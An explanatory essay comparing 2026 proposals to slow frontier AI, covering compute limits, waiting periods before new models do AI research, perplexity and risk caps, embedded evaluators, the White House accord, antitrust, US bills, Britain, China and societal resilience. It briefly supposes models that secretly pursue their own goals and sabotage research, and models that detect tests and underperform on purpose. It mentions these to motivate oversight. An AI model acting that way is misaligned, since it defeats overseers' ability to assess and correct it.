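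The AI Futures Project published four tentative options for the United States on August 5, about a week after the July statement. In September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI improving itself, and a limit on how fast the whole industry advances. Amodei still thinks pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable.

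### Limits on computing power

The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a full pause, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run finished models for customers.

Its second option would let some training continue. For example, companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. In Gan's scenario, racing companies put half their computing power into making models more capable, so this would be at least a tenfold cut. But if computing power doubled every six months, as it does in that scenario, 5% would be as much after about 20 months as 50% was at the start. The group wants the government to keep measuring how capable models are and to adjust the shares accordingly.

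Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the shares. They might struggle to tell safety research from other research, because a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell. To address this, the group would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company would have little reason to pass off capability research as safety research if its rivals could read it. But Chinese companies could read it too, so research that turned out to improve capabilities could speed up developers that aren't subject to American rules.

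A company could also get around the customers' share by selling cheap access to a friendly start-up that was doing AI research and counting this as serving the public. To catch this, auditors would have to look at what customers did with the models.

### Keeping new models out of AI research

The third option targets recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to wait, perhaps nine months, after training a model before using it for AI research. This would slow progress and give people time to study the model before it helped build its successor. Without that study, a model that secretly pursued its own goals might sabotage the research or pass those goals on to its successor.

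A nine-month lag would hold companies back considerably. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October. Under the rule, OpenAI would have had to do its October research with models that finished training by January.

Amodei also wants the law to require a waiting period. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that he proposes 60 to 90 days. On November 30, Anthropic adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

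The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 instead of stopping. After reading the second essay, Häggström (2026) decided in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to only 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

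Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Amodei said the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. This is a welcome exception, since companies have tended to hold back only after an accident. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost the company much.

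Any waiting period needs a definition of when training ends. Developers keep adjusting a model after the main training run, so without a definition, a company could start the waiting period early and keep improving the model during it.

### Limits on capability

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

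Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the word that did come next, and the passage has N words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the correct words in a four-word passage. Its perplexity is 4, which means it was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers already track perplexity, and measuring it takes only text the model has not seen before.

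Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. For example, a model might get much better at using software without predicting ordinary text any better. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure, perhaps by making a model worse at predicting the kind of text in the test without reducing its useful abilities. He expects that a limit on perplexity would lead companies to use more reinforcement learning.

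Wang and colleagues' results suggest that more reinforcement learning could also make models harder to monitor. That would undo some of the monitoring benefit of a limit on perplexity.

Perplexity also doesn't show how a model's overall abilities compare with people's. Language models became better than people at predicting the next word years ago, long before they could do most office work, so someone would have to work out which level of perplexity corresponds to which danger.

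The AI Futures Project would instead combine many tests into one score, such as Epoch AI's capabilities index, and keep some of the tests private. Private tests stop a company from training a model to look better than it is. Under a limit, though, companies would want their models to look worse, and a model that can recognise a test could underperform on a private one too.

### A ceiling on risk

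The AI Futures Project's fourth option limits risk itself. Independent assessors would study each company's safety case and estimate the danger, and the government might require the monthly chance of an existential catastrophe to stay below 1%. The group considers this the best of its options if a government could do it well. A company with a strong safety case could move ahead, and companies would have a reason to choose safer algorithms even if they were ten times less efficient.

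However, one percent a month is a high limit. A company that stayed just below it for a year would run a risk of about 11%, and three such companies would together run a risk of about 30%. The number is only an example, but a much lower limit would be hard to enforce because nobody can measure such small risks. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe already differ by a factor of about ten. Assessors whose income depended on the companies would have a reason to prefer the lower forecasts, and the group itself warns that subjective estimates give an incompetent or malicious government more room to do harm.

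### Evaluators inside the companies

All these limits depend on someone being able to see what a company is doing. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. He cites bank supervisors as a precedent, though on-site examiners at JPMorgan Chase missed warning signs.

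By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

It is harder to tell how much the evaluators have seen. METR, one of the organisations Amodei had suggested for the job, published a report in November on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own work on AI research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders could hardly have reached these conclusions from released models alone. But Anthropic redacted part of the report,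 so readers cannot check some of the reasoning.

Evaluators check and report, but the company decides whether to stop and which evaluators to admit. In September, Anthropic promised to let evaluators in, but White reports that it did not submit its Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute that month. The institute later tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, but a regulator could not plan around such irregular access.

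### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should have:

- controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use;
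- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three and makes sure somebody fixes any problems.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3. The companies then agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by January 31. They only "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by then, and nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies also hire the auditors themselves. Before the financial crisis, issuers of mortgage bonds similarly paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and many of those ratings were far too generous.

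Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, although the signatories accept that laws may eventually make sense. Amodei signed it, but two months later he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The accord also sets no limit on the speed of development. It could still help with pacing by making companies collect evidence that a later limit would need, provided somebody outside the companies sees that evidence.

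The administration has more influence than the accord suggests. In October, its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, requiring approval before a model's release.

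Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know how the government vets models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government holds every company to the same standard. A president can also abandon an informal system overnight, much as one suspended the rules on virus research.

### The antitrust obstacle

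Amodei's second step asks companies to agree on limits, and he acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, because such agreements usually harm customers. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the court said that argument should be made to Congress.

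On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Executives who say similar things have not necessarily agreed to anything, and American law generally protects companies that ask the government for new rules. But private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so even a weak lawsuit may make company lawyers nervous about safety talks.

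Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering such talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

The government does not seem eager to prosecute. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, helps lead the White House task force, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Customers can still sue, and a future chairman may take a different view.

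A company can avoid most of the problem by slowing down alone and announcing it, as Anthropic did with its next model. Its rivals can then decide separately what to do. But companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models hold back partly because they expect others to respond, and companies that can't discuss their plans may struggle to form such expectations. A law that applied to every company would work better, since companies can obey it without agreeing with one another. The perplexity limits in Altman and Brockman's proposal would probably need one too, unless the companies were willing to risk more lawsuits.

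### Three bills in Congress

In September, Senator Kennedy was preparing an AI "kill switch" bill, Senator Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Senator Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect any of these proposals to advance. By December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

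Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations to check the models. This could give the regulator more expertise than it could afford to employ, but the FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that it would still need its own engineers to review those organisations' work.

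The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the strongest proposal. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before internal use and before release. The bill would therefore cover internal prototypes like the one in the Hugging Face attack. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

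SAFE AI is the first of the three bills to address pacing directly. It would let the federal AI testing centre limit how fast capabilities grow, or what goes into developing a model, and require companies to maintain "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think the centre could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The centre would set the exact limits and could adjust them as it learns. This approach is sensible for such an uncertain risk and close to Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, but it relies heavily on an agency that already lacks money and stable leadership.

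Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which is as long as the whole period of very rapid progress in Gan's scenario. The commerce secretary could almost immediately start issuing emergency orders to halt development, but might not know when to do so until the evaluators were in place.

Amodei's principles resemble SAFE AI in several ways. He would let the government block internal training and use as well as releases. Stanton quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process", which would protect companies from arbitrary orders but might delay urgent ones.

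None of these bills is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders say AI will be a priority. Stanton found experts divided about what will follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto any new regulation, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may have seen the consequences of doing nothing. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house. Of the three bills, only SAFE AI has a Republican backer, and it has just one.

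Public support may be less of a problem, since a poll for Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. But that president will not take office until January 2029.

### Britain and China

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), published by his office, says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham indicated these principles should come before a British AI bill. That order is risky because a compact could take years, and Britain's AI Security Institute would have no legal right to test models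 in the meantime. A British law could not bind every frontier AI developer, but it could require companies that sell in Britain to submit their models for testing.

China rejected Amodei's first proposal. White reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused American organisations of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down. Other officials sounded more worried. In the same month, the head of China's state security ministry warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party. In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in the party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That month, China's economic planning agency also said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards.

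China has not agreed to slow down, but because it takes the danger seriously, it looks less like the rival in Carlsmith's account who doubts that the danger exists. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would not limit AI development, but it might help officials on each side learn how the other reacts to bad news.

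If American companies slowed down alone, they would still have to worry about Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. This is plausible while Chinese developers are behind and use American models heavily, but the effect would shrink as they caught up. Amodei would try to preserve the American lead by tightening export controls, denying China remote access to data centres, and acting against companies that train their models on American ones. China may see these measures as an attempt to hold it back, which would make it harder to take his third step, coordinating with the Chinese government.

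### Who would gain power?

Rules on pacing could also help the companies that are already ahead. Testing and audits cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than they cost a new company. The requirement to use 70% of computing power for customers would be even harder on a start-up that had no customers yet, unless the government exempted it. If every company may use 5% of its computing power to make models more capable, the company with the most chips still has the most computing power for that research. An absolute limit on capability instead helps competitors, because they can catch up while the leader waits.

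Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, supports independent evaluators but said in September that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". Microsoft has a commercial interest in saying this because it competes with the companies that would help set the rules. His worry is still reasonable when applied to the White House accord. The six companies that signed it, which do not include Microsoft, also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could favour standards that suit their own methods and put everyone else at a disadvantage.

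Carlsmith thinks the pressure to centralise power comes mostly from making several developers slow down together. A company that slows down alone needs no authority over its rivals. A national regulator needs authority over developers, but courts and elections can check it. No comparable institution exists for the whole world, and he doubts that creating one would be wise even if it greatly reduced the risk from AI.

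One suggestion he mentions is for countries to build data centres that are vulnerable to attack, so that each could disable the others' if an agreement broke down. This would need less central authority, but it would be safe only if no country attacked by mistake.

A government could reduce the domestic problem by publishing its standards, exempting developers too small to be dangerous, and letting companies challenge orders in court. These protections would slow some decisions. SAFE AI's emergency orders suggest a compromise in which the government can stop a company quickly but must justify the decision afterwards.

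### Would resilience be a better investment?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer an alternative to concentrating on the frontier. They call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they expect the speed of its effects on society to depend more on people and organisations than on the models' capabilities. They want governments to reform institutions, and they consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

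Resilience means being able to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital can keep paper records in case an attack disables its computers, and a government can pay programmers to fix the old software that banks and water companies depend on. These measures don't require China's cooperation or an inspector who understands the latest model, and they also work against a secret project or a published model that no regulator could recall.

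Resilience fails if the harm is too large to recover from, the case that worries most supporters of pacing. It also takes time to build. Companies can use AI to find software flaws much faster than a small water company can repair them, and slowing frontier AI development would give the water company more time. Resilience and pacing compete for money and political attention, but resilience looks like a good investment whether or not pacing succeeds, and it would make mistakes in pacing less harmful.

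### How the proposals compare

The table shows what each proposal would contribute to the four parts of risk-control capacity. Only the White House accord and the steps Anthropic has taken by itself are in force.

| Proposal | Knowledge | Technical means | Authority | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power | Auditors see how companies use their chips | Limits research directly, but weakens as chips multiply | Needs a government order or law | Officials must keep adjusting the shares |
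| Nine-month lag on research models | Gives people time to study each model | Auditors must track which models do research | Needs a government order or law | Costs companies more as AI research improves |
| Ceiling on risk | Rests on assessors' judgment | Flexible, but nobody can measure small risks | Needs a regulator that acts on the estimates | Vulnerable to pressure on assessors |
| Five legislative principles | Embedded evaluators and mandatory tests | Waiting period and a general speed limit | Government could block training and release | Anthropic follows parts of them voluntarily |
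| Limits based on perplexity | One shared measure, which misses some abilities | Easy to calculate and to game | Only the companies' agreement | Depends on rivals and on antitrust law |
| White House accord | Internal teams and outside auditors | Companies' own controls, with no speed limit | No legal force | Depends on the companies and the president |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations check models | Evaluations | Government could block models, but sets no binding standards | Not yet law |
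| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations check models | Approval before release | Licensing power | Not yet law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Limits on growth and required human oversight | Broadest powers, most of them after 18 months | Not yet law, with one Republican backer |
| Manchester Compact | Disclosure and independent checks | None specified so far | International principles | Depends on the G20 |
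| Societal resilience | Needs less knowledge of frontier models | Repairs, backups and stronger institutions | Mostly existing powers | Needs steady spending but no agreement with rivals |
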